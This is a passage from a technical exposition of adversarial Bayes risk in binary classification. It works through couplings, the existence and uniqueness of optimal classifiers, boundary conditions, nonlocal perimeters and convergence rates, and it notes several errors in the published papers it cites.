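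Unlike in the equal-variance case, the risk stays below ½ for every budget. The gap between the two distributions' quantiles grows without bound towards the tails, so it eventually exceeds any budget. Some label-1 inputs therefore lie far enough out that classifying them as label 1 lowers the risk.

### The five-piece coupling

A single shift cannot prove that these boundaries are optimal, because the wide distribution has excess mass on both sides. Pydi and Jog instead cut each distribution into five pieces, a central one and two on each side, and pair each piece of one with the corresponding piece of the other. For ε = 0.25, the two points in a pair may be at most 0.5 apart. The table combines each piece on the left with its counterpart on the right.

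| Piece | Wide distribution: distance from 0 | Mass | Narrow distribution: distance from 0 | Mass | Mass in close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | below 0.50 | 0.196 | below 0.50 | 0.380 | 0.196 |
| Intermediate, both sides | 0.50 to 2.07 | 0.503 | 0.50 to 1.57 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Tails, both sides | above 2.07 | 0.301 | above 1.57 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Total | | 1.000 | | 1.000 | 0.816 |

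The tails begin at m + ε for the wide distribution and at m − ε for the narrow one. The pieces pair up as follows:

- **Tails.** The two densities are equal at the inner edges of the tails, and beyond these edges the wide distribution's density falls more slowly. Moving the narrow tail outwards by 2ε therefore places it entirely under the wide tail.
- **Centre.** The narrow distribution has the higher density here, so all the wide distribution's mass can pair with identical points.
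- **Intermediate pieces.** The inner edge, 0.50, is the distance at which the two distributions have equal mass in these pieces. The quantile coupling then pairs all of it. The outer edges are exactly 0.5 apart and the inner edges coincide.

For the intermediate pieces, Pydi and Jog must check that no pair between those edges is more than 0.5 apart. They do this by comparing the cumulative distributions of the two pieces. The difference between these distributions starts and ends at zero and changes direction only once, so it never changes sign. Every point from the wide distribution therefore lies at least as far out as its partner. Repeating the comparison after shifting one piece by 2ε shows that no such point is more than 2ε farther out than its partner.

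Close pairs have a total mass of 0.816, so D_ε is at most 0.184. The region with m = 1.82 gives a lower bound of 0.184, so D_ε = 0.184 and the risk is ½ × 0.816 = 0.408.

The same construction works when the means differ, but the two boundaries are no longer symmetric, so each needs its own balance condition. Suppose the narrow distribution's mean is 1 instead of 0. Without an adversary, the best classifier assigns label 0 between −0.18 and 2.85 and has a risk of 0.305. With ε = 0.25, the interval widens to between −0.48 and 3.44, and the risk rises to 0.367. Pydi and Jog prove this result only in one dimension.

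### Uniform distributions and other examples

Let one class be uniform on an interval I and the other uniform on an interval J, with I no longer than J. The best classifier gives the label of the first class to every point within ε of I. This protects all inputs from I, and the adversary can cause an error on an input from J only if it lies within 2ε of I. The risk is therefore

R*(ε) = ½ × (the share of J that lies within 2ε of I).

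The theorem in Pydi and Jog's 2019 text omits the factor ½, but the factor follows from their proof, which shows that D_ε is one minus this share.

For I = [0, 1], J = [0, 2] and ε = 0.1, expanding I by 0.2 gives [−0.2, 1.2]. This interval contains 60% of J, so the risk is 0.3, compared with 0.25 without an adversary. The risk reaches ½ at ε = 0.5, when the expanded interval covers all of J.

This example also exposes a mistake in the written proof. The proof stretches the part of I between 0.4 and 1 over the part of J between 0 and 1.2, which moves the point 0.4 to 0, twice the allowed distance of 0.2. A diagram in the same paper shows a coupling that works. Between 0 and 0.8, I has a higher density than J, so J's mass there can pair with identical points of I. The part of I between 0.8 and 1 then stretches over the part of J between 0.8 and 1.2, and no point moves by more than 0.2. The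 close pairs have a total mass of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, as the formula requires.

The adversarial risk also depends on where I lies within J. Moving I to [0.5, 1.5] leaves the total variation distance and the ordinary Bayes risk unchanged but raises the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 from 0.3 to 0.35. The adversary can now exploit a boundary on each side of I, whereas before, one end of I coincided with an end of J.

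Pydi and Jog use similar piecewise couplings for symmetric triangular distributions of different widths, provided that the budget is small relative to those widths.

In one dimension, Frank's conditions can also be used to find the best classifier without a coupling, because they leave only a few candidate regions whose risks can be compared directly. In one of Frank's examples, two thirds of inputs have label 1, with density (1 − x)/2 between −1 and 1, and the rest have label 0, with density (1 + x)/2. The best classifier assigns label 1 below (1 + ε)/3, and its risk is (2/9)(1 + ε)². At ε ≈ 0.225 this risk reaches ⅓, the same as the risk of always assigning label 1. For all larger budgets, always assigning label 1 is optimal. The boundary is at about 0.41 when this change occurs, well inside the range of the data, so the best classifier changes abruptly although the risk does not jump.

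## Does a best classifier exist, is it unique, and what does it look like?

In d-dimensional Euclidean space, some decision region always attains the adversarial Bayes risk, although the risk is defined as an infimum over all regions and need not be attained in general. There may be several such optimal regions, and they can differ in their error on unperturbed inputs. On the line, they have a simple structure when the distributions have densities, but much less is known in higher dimensions.

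### Why existence needs a proof

The point-by-point construction of the Bayes classifier fails against an adversary because the label at one point affects the loss at every point within ε of it. Another approach is to take a sequence of regions whose risks approach R*(ε) and look for a limit, but the sequence may not have one. For example, if the n-th region consists of alternate strips of width 1/n, its share of every interval approaches one half as n grows, but no single region fills exactly half of every interval.

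Sets of probability zero also matter here, although we can ignore them in the ordinary problem. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), consider the classifier that assigns label 1 to inputs above 1. If it also assigns label 1 to every rational number, its ordinary error rate stays at 0.159. But every input then lies within ε of a point labelled 1, so the adversary can cause an error on every label-0 input. With ε = 0.5, the adversarial risk rises from 0.309 to 0.654.

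Three groups have proved existence under different assumptions. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021 conference version) considers universally measurable regions, which are those to which every probability distribution on the Borel sets can assign a probability, and shows that expansion preserves this property. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) lets the adversary move inputs by strictly less than ε, which avoids most measurability problems. Pydi and Jog use the theory of capacities to prove existence in Euclidean space as part of their equilibrium theorem.

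| Source | Space | Moves allowed | Regions | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | d-dimensional | At most ε | Universally measurable | The norm's unit ball is strictly convex or a polytope |
| Bungert and colleagues | Separable metric space | Less than ε | Borel | A suitable reference measure exists |
| Pydi and Jog | d-dimensional, any norm | At most ε | Lebesgue measurable | None |

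The condition on the unit ball covers the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and Awasthi and colleagues say that their result holds for every norm. The reference measure in the second row must give positive weight everywhere within reach of the data, and positive measure to every set that has positive probability under the data. It must also be locally doubling, meaning that doubling the radius of a very small ball multiplies its measure by a bounded factor. In ordinary space, the data distribution plus a normal distribution meets these conditions if the data have a density or sit on finitely many points.

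### A short proof

An inequality that Bungert and colleagues prove for their adversary, and that also holds when moves of exactly ε are allowed, leads to a short existence proof:

R_ε(A ∪ B) + R_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ R_ε(A) + R_ε(B).

It follows from the two facts about expansions behind the 2-alternating property.

Call R_ε(A) − R*(ε) the excess of A. Since A ∪ B cannot have a risk below R*(ε), the inequality implies that the excess of A ∩ B is at most the excess of A plus the excess of B. A best region then comes from three steps:

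1. Choose Borel regions A₁, A₂, … such that the excess of Aₙ is at most 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Let Bₙ be the intersection of Aₙ, Aₙ₊₁ and all later regions. Its excess is at most 2⁻ⁿ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + … = 2¹⁻ⁿ.
3. The regions Bₙ grow with n, and their excesses tend to 0. Their union has excess 0, so it is optimal.

The last two steps involve infinitely many regions, so we need to know that the risk cannot jump upwards in the limit. If a sequence of regions grows, their expansions grow to the expansion of their union, and the expansion of the union's complement is no larger than the limit of the expanded complements. If the sequence shrinks, the same holds with the regions and their complements swapped.

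This argument uses neither midpoints nor a norm, so it shows that a best Borel region exists in every complete separable metric space. Pydi and Jog's theorems do not guarantee one in that generality. The same steps apply if the adversary slightly rescales each coordinate or applies a small rotation, two attacks for which Awasthi and colleagues leave existence open.

Bungert and colleagues instead allow the limit of a sequence of regions to be a function with values between 0 and 1, which amounts to a randomised classifier. The strips above then converge to the function that equals ½ everywhere. Almost all threshold sets of an optimal function are optimal regions, by the same averaging argument that showed that randomisation does not help. These limits ignore sets of measure zero, so the last step is to relabel stray points, such as the rational numbers in the example above.

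### Smallest and largest best regions

If A and B both have excess 0, so do their union and intersection. From this, Bungert and colleagues deduce that there is a smallest and a largest best region, up to sets of measure zero.

In one example, the inputs sit at the four corners of a square with sides of length 2ε, and opposite corners have the same label. An adversary limited to moves shorter than ε cannot cause any errors if the classifier gives every point in the open disc of radius ε around each corner the same label as that corner. The labels elsewhere are arbitrary, so there are infinitely many best classifiers.

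The example also shows how much it can matter, for point masses, whether the adversary may move an input by exactly ε or only by less. If moves of exactly ε are allowed, the adversary can bring neighbouring corners together at the midpoint of a side, and the adversarial Bayes risk rises from 0 to ½. The choice makes no difference when the distributions have densities.

The labels a classifier assigns to points farther than ε from all the data never affect the adversarial risk. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) points out that, for the same reason, even a strictly convex training loss may have several solutions.

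### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

The ordinary notion of uniqueness treats two regions as the same if they differ with probability zero. This is too loose, because two such regions can have very different adversarial risks, as the rational numbers show. It can also be too strict. In an example from Frank, 10% of inputs have label 0 and are uniform on [−¼, ¼], and the other 90% have label 1 and are uniform on the rest of [−1, 1]. With ε = ⅛, always answering 1 is optimal and has a risk of 0.1. But answering 0 at any points between −⅛ and ⅛ gives the same risk, because the adversary can move almost every label-0 input out of this interval and almost no label-1 input into it.

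Frank therefore calls two best regions A₁ and A₂ equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set E with

A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ E ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂

is also a best region. In other words, we can relabel any part of the set where they disagree without raising the risk. A set with this freedom is degenerate, and the best classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all best regions are equivalent.

Equivalent regions can still have different error rates without an adversary. In the example, always answering 1 has an ordinary error rate of 0.10, while answering 0 between −⅛ and ⅛ lowers it to 0.05. Frank gives the difference as close to 0.2, but this cannot be right, because only a tenth of the inputs have label 0.

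In another of Frank's examples, the boundary can shift without changing the adversarial risk. Inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. Label 0 is three times as likely as label 1 for inputs up to 0, and the reverse holds above 0. The ordinary Bayes classifier is unique, with a cut-off at 0. But if ε is at most ⅓, the adversarial risk is ¼ + ¾ε for every cut-off t between −ε and ε. Moving the cut-off to the right protects some label-0 inputs near t − ε and exposes exactly as many label-1 inputs near t + ε.

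With ε = 0.2, the cut-offs at −0.2 and 0.2 are both optimal, with a risk of 0.40. The region made up of [−0.1, 0.1] and everything above 0.2 lies between the regions above these two cut-offs, but its risk is about 0.51 because it has more boundary for the adversary to exploit. The choice of cut-off again matters for unperturbed inputs. The ordinary error rate is 0.25 at t = 0 and 0.30 at t = ±0.2, so a designer can gain accuracy by choosing t = 0 without losing any robustness.

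For distributions with densities and ε > 0, Frank proves that uniqueness up to degeneracy is equivalent to each of two other conditions:

- All best regions have the same error rate under attack on label-0 inputs, or all have the same error rate under attack on label-1 inputs.
- Some hardest pair of perturbed distributions has ties with probability zero, where a tie is a point at which both labels are equally likely after weighting by the priors.

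The second condition resembles the one for the ordinary Bayes classifier, but it applies to the data after the attack. In the example with movable cut-offs, one label is three times as likely as the other at every input before the attack, but every optimal attack makes the two labels equally likely throughout the interval from −ε to ε.

Without densities, equivalence may not be transitive. If all label-0 inputs are at −ε and all label-1 inputs are at ε, the regions x > 0, x ≥ 0 and the whole line all have the optimal risk of ½. The region x ≥ 0 is equivalent to each of the other two, but they are not equivalent to each other, because adding the point −ε to x > 0 while leaving out 0 lets the adversary cause every input to be misclassified.

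When the data have densities, uniqueness also determines whether minimising a typical convex training loss leads to the adversarial Bayes risk (Frank, 2024, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*).

### Boundary conditions on the line

Suppose a best region on the line contains an interval from a to b, and both the interval and the gaps beside it are longer than 2ε. The balance condition derived earlier for a single boundary then applies at a, and at b with the labels exchanged:

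p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) and p0(b + ε) = p1(b − ε).

The densities must be continuous at these points, and with unequal priors each density carries the weight of its class. Frank's slope condition, which rules out maxima of the risk, also requires the densities to be differentiable there:

p1′(a + ε) ≥ p0′(a − ε) and p0′(b + ε) ≥ p1′(b − ε).

The balance argument fails for an interval shorter than 2ε, because the adversary can push every label-1 input out of it, and small shifts of a and b no longer have separate effects. Since labelling such an interval 1 protects no label-1 inputs, we can remove it without raising the risk, as with [0, 1.5] in the earlier example. By the same argument, we can fill a gap shorter than 2ε. At a length of exactly 2ε, only the midpoint can be safe, and it has probability zero if the distributions have densities.

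Frank proves that if the distributions have densities, every best region on the line is equivalent up to degeneracy to one whose intervals and gaps are all longer than 2ε. The boundary conditions therefore apply at every budget, whereas an earlier theorem that Frank cites covers only sufficiently small budgets. If the inputs fill an interval and both labels are possible at almost every point in it, the number of separate pieces of the region within ε of that interval never increases as the budget ε grows.

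Under the same assumptions, the only degenerate points are boundary points and points at least ε away from the data. This requires the data to fill an interval. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs form three clusters of width ε with gaps of width ε between them. A best classifier assigns label 1 to the left cluster and label 0 to the right. The middle cluster holds 20% of the inputs, and the adversary can push each of them to whichever side causes an error. The label the classifier assigns to the middle cluster therefore doesn't affect the adversarial risk, even though 80% of the inputs there have true label 0.

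### Frank's worked cases

The theorem reduces the search to a short list of candidate regions, whose endpoints satisfy the boundary conditions and whose intervals and gaps are long enough. Comparing their risks then identifies a best classifier. For N(0,1) and N(2,1) with ε ≠ 1, the boundary conditions hold only at the midpoint, 1, and the slope condition rules out a switch from label 1 to label 0 there. The remaining candidates are the cut-off at 1 and the two constant classifiers.

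| Example | Budgets with a unique best classifier | What happens at other positive budgets |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(2,1) | ε < 1 | The two constant classifiers tie |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviations 1 and 2 | All | – |
| Linear densities, two thirds of inputs with label 1 | All except ε ≈ 0.225 | A cut-off ties with always answering 1 |
| Label 0 only in the middle | All | – |
| Labels three times as likely on either side of 0 | None | Cut-offs tie up to ε = ⅓, and the two constants tie from there on |

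For any two normal distributions with equal variance and equal priors, the best classifier is unique exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. When ε equals half that distance, Frank lists the midpoint cut-off and the two constant classifiers as the best classifiers. This list is incomplete because every cut-off has a risk of ½ at this ε, as the calculation for N(0,1) and N(2,1) showed.

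When the means are equal and the variances differ, the best classifier always does better than a constant one and is unique for every ε. In all the other examples, some best region has its boundaries within ε of those of the ordinary Bayes classifier, but here the boundary moved by 0.46 when ε was 0.25.

The slopes of the densities explain the exception. Frank proves that if one density rises and the other falls around a point where they cross, then for small enough ε the boundary conditions have a solution within ε of that point. When the means are equal, both densities fall at the crossing point, so this result does not apply. Even when it does apply, the solution need not belong to a best region. Under mild continuity conditions, Frank proves that some best region has nearby boundaries if the inputs as a whole are uniform on an interval or if each input has only one possible label.

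If the adversarial Bayes classifier's boundary is close to the ordinary Bayes classifier's, this limits how much accuracy it loses on unperturbed data. Suppose the ordinary and adversarial Bayes regions each consist of M intervals, their corresponding endpoints differ by at most ε, and neither weighted density exceeds K. Frank shows that the ordinary error rate of the adversarial Bayes classifier is then at most 4εMK above the Bayes risk. In higher dimensions, Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the two classifiers in terms of ε when the Bayes boundary is regular enough.

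### More than one dimension

In two or more dimensions, a boundary can have corners, cusps and tight bends, which cannot occur on the line. Bungert and colleagues prove that, under the Euclidean norm, for every ε > 0 some best region has a smooth boundary, even if the data consist of isolated points. Near each of its points, the boundary is the graph of a C^{1,1/3} function, so it has a tangent everywhere, and its slope changes by at most a constant times r^{1/3} over a short distance r. They do not claim that the exponent 1/3 is the best possible, but they expect no general result beyond C^{1,1}, for which the change is at most a constant times r.

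This kind of smoothness is weaker than what holds on the line, where intervals and gaps are longer than 2ε, so a ball of radius ε fits on both sides of every boundary point. In higher dimensions, Frank proves this for one side at a time. For distributions with densities, every best region is equivalent to a union of ε-balls, and also to a region whose complement is a union of ε-balls.

Awasthi and colleagues claim in their theorem that a best region exists and that at least one is "pseudo-certifiably robust", which means that every point lies in or on the edge of an ε-ball whose points all share its label. The second claim fails in the plane. Let ε = 1, and put label-1 inputs at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and label-0 inputs at (0, −1.75) and (0, 1.75). Inputs with different labels are slightly more than 2 apart, so the adversarial Bayes risk is 0, and every best region must label the unit disc around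 each input correctly. Every disc of radius 1 that contains or touches the point (0, 0.5) overlaps both a label-0 disc and a label-1 disc, so no best region can have the claimed property at that point, whichever label it assigns there.

A smooth boundary can still pass between the four discs, but it has to bend more tightly than a circle of radius 1. The conclusion still holds if each input is spread over a very small disc so that the distributions have densities. Frank reports that Bungert and colleagues also found a distribution for which no best region has tangent balls on both sides at every boundary point.

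The one-dimensional method therefore does not work beyond one dimension, because it depends on replacing every best region with one that has enough room on both sides. Matching a coupling with a region can still identify one best classifier, as it does for normal distributions with equal covariance. It is an open question whether couplings can also find all the others.

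## How fast does the risk rise as the budget grows?

The gap R*(ε) − R*(0) is the extra error that an adversary can force on every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of p0 and p1. With equally likely labels, the formulas for the two risks give

R*(ε) − R*(0) = ½ [ TV(p0, p1) − D_ε(p0, p1) ].

The gap is 0 at ε = 0 and cannot exceed ½ TV(p0, p1). It reaches this maximum, and the risk reaches ½, once 2ε is at least W∞(p0, p1).

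In Euclidean space, the gap stays at zero exactly when some Bayes classifier has no correctly classified inputs within ε of its boundary, apart from a set of probability zero. If a constant classifier is optimal without an adversary, the gap is zero at every budget, because a constant classifier has no boundary. The gap is also zero if the classes lie more than 2ε apart, since both risks are then 0. If the inputs instead form two distant clusters, and a random 10% of the inputs in each cluster carry the other cluster's label, both risks are 0.1 until the budget is large enough to bring inputs from different clusters together.

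Between the extremes, the gap can rise in jumps. In the earlier example, label-1 inputs sit at 0, 1 and 2 and label-0 inputs at 3, 8 and 9. The risk is 0 until ε reaches 0.5, when the adversary can move 2 and 3 to the same point and the risk jumps to 1/6. It jumps again to 1/3 at ε = 3 and to 1/2 at ε = 3.5. In the earlier coin-toss example, even a tiny budget can raise the risk from 0 to almost 1/2. Any general limit on how fast the gap grows therefore needs assumptions about the distributions.

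### The slope for normal distributions

For two normal distributions with means μ0 < μ1 and a common standard deviation σ, differentiating the closed-form risk gives the slope

dR*/dε = (1/σ) φ( ( (μ1 − μ0)/2 − ε ) / σ ),

where φ is the standard normal density. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), the slope at zero is φ(1), or about 0.242, so a budget of 0.01 adds about 0.0024 to the risk. The slope rises to 0.399 as ε approaches 1, because the adversary reaches into denser parts of both distributions. It then drops to zero, since the risk can't exceed ½.

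Classes that are farther apart have a smaller slope, but their risk grows faster in relative terms. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the slope at zero budget is 0.054. A budget of 0.1 then raises the risk by 26%, from 0.0228 to 0.0287, compared with 16% for N(0,1) and N(2,1).

In many dimensions, the slope depends on the norm. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates and a half-difference of 0.1 in each, the slope at zero is 0.024 for an ℓ1 budget, 0.242 for a Euclidean budget and 2.42 for an ℓ∞ budget. The ordinary error rate is 0.159 in all three cases, but the largest slope is about 100 times the smallest.

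### Adversarial risk as ordinary risk plus a perimeter

For small ε, the band around the boundary where perturbations add errors has an area roughly proportional to ε. Bungert and colleagues therefore divide the added risk by ε to define the nonlocal perimeter, which for equally likely labels is

Per_ε(A) = (1/2ε) [ p0(points outside A closer than ε to A) + p1(points of A closer than ε to Aᶜ) ].

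The adversarial risk then splits exactly into two parts:

R_ε(A) = R(A) + ε Per_ε(A).

This holds exactly for every ε when the adversary may move inputs by less than ε. The perimeter is called "nonlocal" because it depends on a band of positive width, while an ordinary perimeter depends only on the boundary.

For the cut-off at 1 between N(0,1) and N(2,1), the nonlocal perimeter is 0.300 at ε = 0.5 and 0.254 at ε = 0.1. As ε shrinks to zero, the perimeter approaches the average of the two densities at the boundary. Both densities equal φ(1) ≈ 0.242 there, so the slope of the risk at ε = 0 is 0.242.

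The slope and the limiting perimeter generally agree because no other region improves much on a Bayes region when the budget ε is small. The gap is at most the Bayes region's perimeter term. Another region may have a smaller perimeter, but its ordinary error is higher. If the two densities cross at different slopes, shifting the boundary by a small distance s adds an error of order s² and reduces the perimeter term by at most order εs. The best shift is of order ε, and the net reduction is only of order ε². To first order, the gap is therefore ε times the weighted perimeter of the Bayes region.

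When the two classes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the boundary consists of the two points ±1.36, and the slope at zero is 2φ(1.36), about 0.317. If the slope stayed constant, the gap at ε = 0.25 would be 0.079. The actual gap is 0.069, because the best boundary moves outwards as ε grows, to where there are fewer inputs to attack. By ε = 1 the slope has fallen to 0.029.

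### Which Bayes classifier remains as the budget vanishes

If both labels are equally likely over a whole stretch of inputs, there are many Bayes classifiers, and a small adversary can break the tie. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, study the limit as ε goes to 0. For continuous densities, the nonlocal perimeter tends to

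Per(A) = ½ ∫ over the boundary of A of [ p0(x) + p1(x) ],

the length or surface area of the boundary weighted by the density of inputs. Their form of convergence, Gamma-convergence, is designed so that minimisers of the approximating problems lead to minimisers of the limit.

Their theorem says that any sequence of best regions for budgets shrinking to zero has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes region with the least weighted perimeter. Convergence here means that the volume on which the labels differ tends to zero. To see why, subtract R*(0) from the adversarial risk and divide by ε, which does not change the best region:

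[ R(A) − R*(0) ] / ε + Per_ε(A).

The first term is zero for a Bayes region, so the result depends on the perimeter. For any other fixed region, the first term grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Suppose the two labels are equally likely at every input between −1 and 1, with label 0 gradually becoming more likely to the left of this interval and label 1 to the right. Let the inputs have density 0.1(1 + x²) in the interval. Every cut-off t in the interval is a Bayes classifier. As long as the band within ε of t stays inside the interval, the adversary adds 0.1ε(1 + t² + ε²/3) to its risk. The cut-off at 0, where inputs are rarest, therefore has the lowest adversarial risk of these classifiers.

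The theorem assumes a bounded domain on which the density of inputs stays above some positive constant. The class densities must be bounded and cannot oscillate too much, but they may have jumps. The theorem also requires a regularity condition, which holds if the densities are continuous and a Bayes region of least perimeter has a smooth enough boundary.

This condition matters in one of Bungert and Stinson's own examples. Between −2 and 2, the densities weighted by the priors are constant on three stretches:

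| Stretch | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 3/16 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 5/16 |

Every cut-off from −1 to 1 is a Bayes classifier with a risk of ¼. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 at the others, but adversarial training does not select the cut-off at −1. For ε up to ½, every cut-off between −1 + ε and 1 − ε attains the adversarial Bayes risk, (1 + ε)/4. Lowering the perimeter to 3/16 requires a cut-off at least ε to the left of −1, which adds at least 3ε/16 to the ordinary error. The theorem does not apply here because the regularity condition fails.

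### Convergence without stray pieces

Convergence in volume allows a best region to have a thin spike or a tiny island far from the Bayes region. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, rule this out by proving that, within any bounded closed set, the Hausdorff distance between the best region and the Bayes region tends to 0 as ε does. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other, so a single faraway point makes it large even though the point has zero volume.

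This requires the weighted densities to have different gradients wherever they are equal. Without that condition, there may be a smallest and a largest Bayes region, and Morris and Murray show that the limiting boundary lies between the boundaries of these two regions.

The proof considers removing a set E, such as a small ball, from a region A. Suppose that throughout E, the weighted density of label 0 exceeds that of label 1 by at least δ. Removing E then lowers the ordinary error by at least δ times the volume of the part of A inside E. The removal also creates new boundary, but the risk this adds shrinks with the budget ε, while the reduction in ordinary error does not. For a small enough budget, a best region therefore cannot contain any part of such a ball.

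Morris and Murray prove that in d dimensions the distance shrinks at least as fast as ε^{1/(d+2)} as ε goes to 0. In the plane the bound is proportional to ε^{1/4}, so halving it requires a budget 16 times smaller. They expect the true order to be ε. This holds in the example with standard deviations 1 and 2, where the boundary moves outwards by about 5ε/3 for small ε.

### How the boundary moves

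García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat the budget as a kind of time and follow the best boundary from its known position at ε = 0. For a boundary t on the line where the label changes from 0 to 1, differentiating the balance condition p1(t + ε) = p0(t − ε) with respect to ε gives

dt/dε = − [ p0′(t − ε) + p1′(t + ε) ] / [ p1′(t + ε) − p0′(t − ε) ].

At ε = 0, the numerator contains the slope of the sum of the two densities, and the denominator is positive at a clean crossing. The boundary therefore starts to move towards inputs where the summed density is lower. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), the two slopes in the numerator cancel, so the boundary stays at 1.

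Each boundary point has its own equation, which standard software can solve without optimisation. The solutions give a candidate for the best region. García Trillos and Murray use the transport problem to prove that, on the real line and under mild conditions, this candidate is a global minimiser for all budgets up to some positive ε0.

In higher dimensions, the initial speed of the boundary has an additional term proportional to the boundary's curvature. Suppose two normal distributions in the plane share a centre, with standard deviation 1 for label 0 and 2 for label 1. The Bayes boundary is a circle of radius 1.92. The change in density alone would move it outwards at a rate of 1.67 per unit of budget. The curvature term reduces this rate to 0.95, because a smaller circle has a smaller circumference.

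Adding ε times the weighted perimeter to the ordinary risk would make the boundary start moving at the same speed as it does under an adversary with budget ε. García Trillos and Murray infer that a weak adversary makes the best boundary shorter and smoother. Their optimality result in higher dimensions assumes that the evolution equation has regular solutions.

### Boundary susceptibility

The gap has a finite slope at zero budget only if the Bayes region has a finite weighted perimeter. Without this restriction, the gap can grow faster than linearly. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) determines how much faster it can grow for the worst distribution of a given smoothness.

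They define the boundary susceptibility probability B_ε(A) as the probability that an input has a point with the other predicted label within distance ε. Unlike the nonlocal perimeter, it also counts inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so for a given region it depends only on where inputs fall. For every classifier and distribution, they prove the two-sided bound

½ [ R(A) − R*(0) + B_ε(A) ] ≤ R_ε(A) − R*(0) ≤ R(A) − R*(0) + B_ε(A).

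Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has label 1. If the classifier gives the same label to every point the adversary can reach from x, the adversary cannot change the prediction, and the excess error at x is the same as without an adversary. If the adversary can reach both labels, it always causes an error. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability ½ − |η(x) − ½|, so the excess error is ½ + |η(x) − ½|, which lies between ½ and 1. Averaging over inputs gives both bounds.

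For N(0,1) and N(2,1) with ε = 0.5, the Bayes cut-off has B_ε = 0.242. The excess risk must therefore lie between 0.121 and 0.242, and its actual value is 0.150.

### The worst case for smooth distributions

Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs lie in the unit cube, that their density is between two positive constants, and that the budget is measured in Euclidean distance. Two further conditions determine how intricate the boundary can be.

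The first limits how quickly η can change. It has smoothness β_j along coordinate j. For β_j up to 1, moving a distance s along that coordinate changes η by at most a constant times s^{β_j}. Larger values of β_j impose similar limits on the derivatives. The second, the margin condition, limits how many inputs are nearly ambiguous:

P( |η(X) − ½| ≤ s ) ≤ C s^α for every s > 0.

With a larger margin exponent α, fewer inputs have η near the ambiguous value ½. Zhang and colleagues also restrict which exponents can occur together. If the smoothness is the same in every direction and α·min(1, β) > 1, η cannot cross ½ inside the cube, so a constant classifier is optimal and the gap is zero.

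Write β for the lowest smoothness in any direction. The largest gap that any distribution in the class can have is, up to constant factors:

| α × β | Order of the largest gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | ε^{β(1+α)/(β+1)} | β = 1, α = ½: ε^{3/4} |
| Exactly 1, with β above 1 | ε log(e/ε) | β = 2, α = ½ |
| Exactly 1, with β at most 1 | ε | β = 1, α = 1 |
| Above 1 | ε | β = 2, α = 1 (at least two dimensions) |

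The paper's main formula omits the case where α and β are both exactly 1, but its proof covers it.

With smoothness 1 and margin exponent ½, the power is 1 × 1.5 / 2 = ¾. At a budget of ε = 0.0001, ε^{3/4} is 0.001, ten times what a linear law with the same constant would give. Dividing the budget by 10,000 divides the largest gap by only about 1,000. If η instead crosses ½ at a steady slope, as in the normal example, both exponents can be 1 and the gap is linear in the budget.

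### Erasing a region or keeping it

The lower bound uses distributions for which η dips below ½ on many short intervals. The classifier can label each dip 1, like its surroundings, or label it 0. The smoothness condition allows a dip of width h to have a depth of about h^β, so labelling it 1 adds an ordinary error of about h^β × h = h^{β+1}. Labelling it 0 creates a boundary, and the inputs near that boundary add an error of about ε.

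The two increases in risk are equal when h is ε^{1/(β+1)}. The margin condition limits the number of dips, M. The dips have a total length of Mh, and their values are all within about h^β of ½, so Mh can be at most about h^{αβ}. M can therefore be about h^{αβ−1}, which gives a total increase in risk of Mε.

With β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 0.0001 again, and ignoring constants, the dips are 0.01 wide and ten of them fit. Each dip adds 0.0001 to the risk whether it is erased or kept, so the ten add 0.001. Wider dips would do less damage because fewer of them fit, and narrower ones would do less because erasing them adds little risk. The most damaging width depends on the budget, so this construction uses a different distribution for each ε and does not give a single distribution whose gap follows ε^{3/4} at all small budgets.

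When αβ is above 1, the margin condition rules out many small dips, and a single crossing raises the risk by about ε. In the critical case with β above 1, one distribution can have dips whose widths keep halving, such as ⅛, 1/16 and 1/32. Each dip wide enough to be worth keeping raises the risk by about ε, and there are about log(1/ε) of them, so the total increase is about ε log(1/ε). The same distribution gives this rate for every small budget.

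Zhang and colleagues construct a classifier that fits polynomials on small cells, and use it to show that no distribution in the class does worse. If the smoothness is the same in every direction, the cells must be at least about ε^{1/(β+1)} wide, the same scale as the dips. Smaller cells would let the classifier follow η more closely but would expose more boundary.

With n training examples, the best achievable worst-case excess consists of the gap from the table and an estimation error of order n^{−b(1+α)/(2b+d)}, where b is the harmonic mean of the smoothness values across the d coordinates. Greater smoothness in directions other than the roughest can therefore reduce the estimation error but not the order of the gap. In one dimension with β = 1 and α = ½, the estimation error is of order n^{−1/2} and the gap is of order ε^{3/4}, so they balance at ε = n^{−2/3}. Above that budget, more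 data do not improve the order of the total.

A learner may also have to choose between ordinary and adversarial accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when β is at most 1 and αβ is below 1, there is a range of budgets over which no classifier attains the best worst-case rate for both. In the same one-dimensional example with ε = n^{−1/2}, the best adversarial excess is of order n^{−3/8}. Requiring the best ordinary rate raises it to order n^{−1/3}. The ratio of the two rates is n^{1/24}, only about 1.8 for a million examples.

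### Concentration of measure

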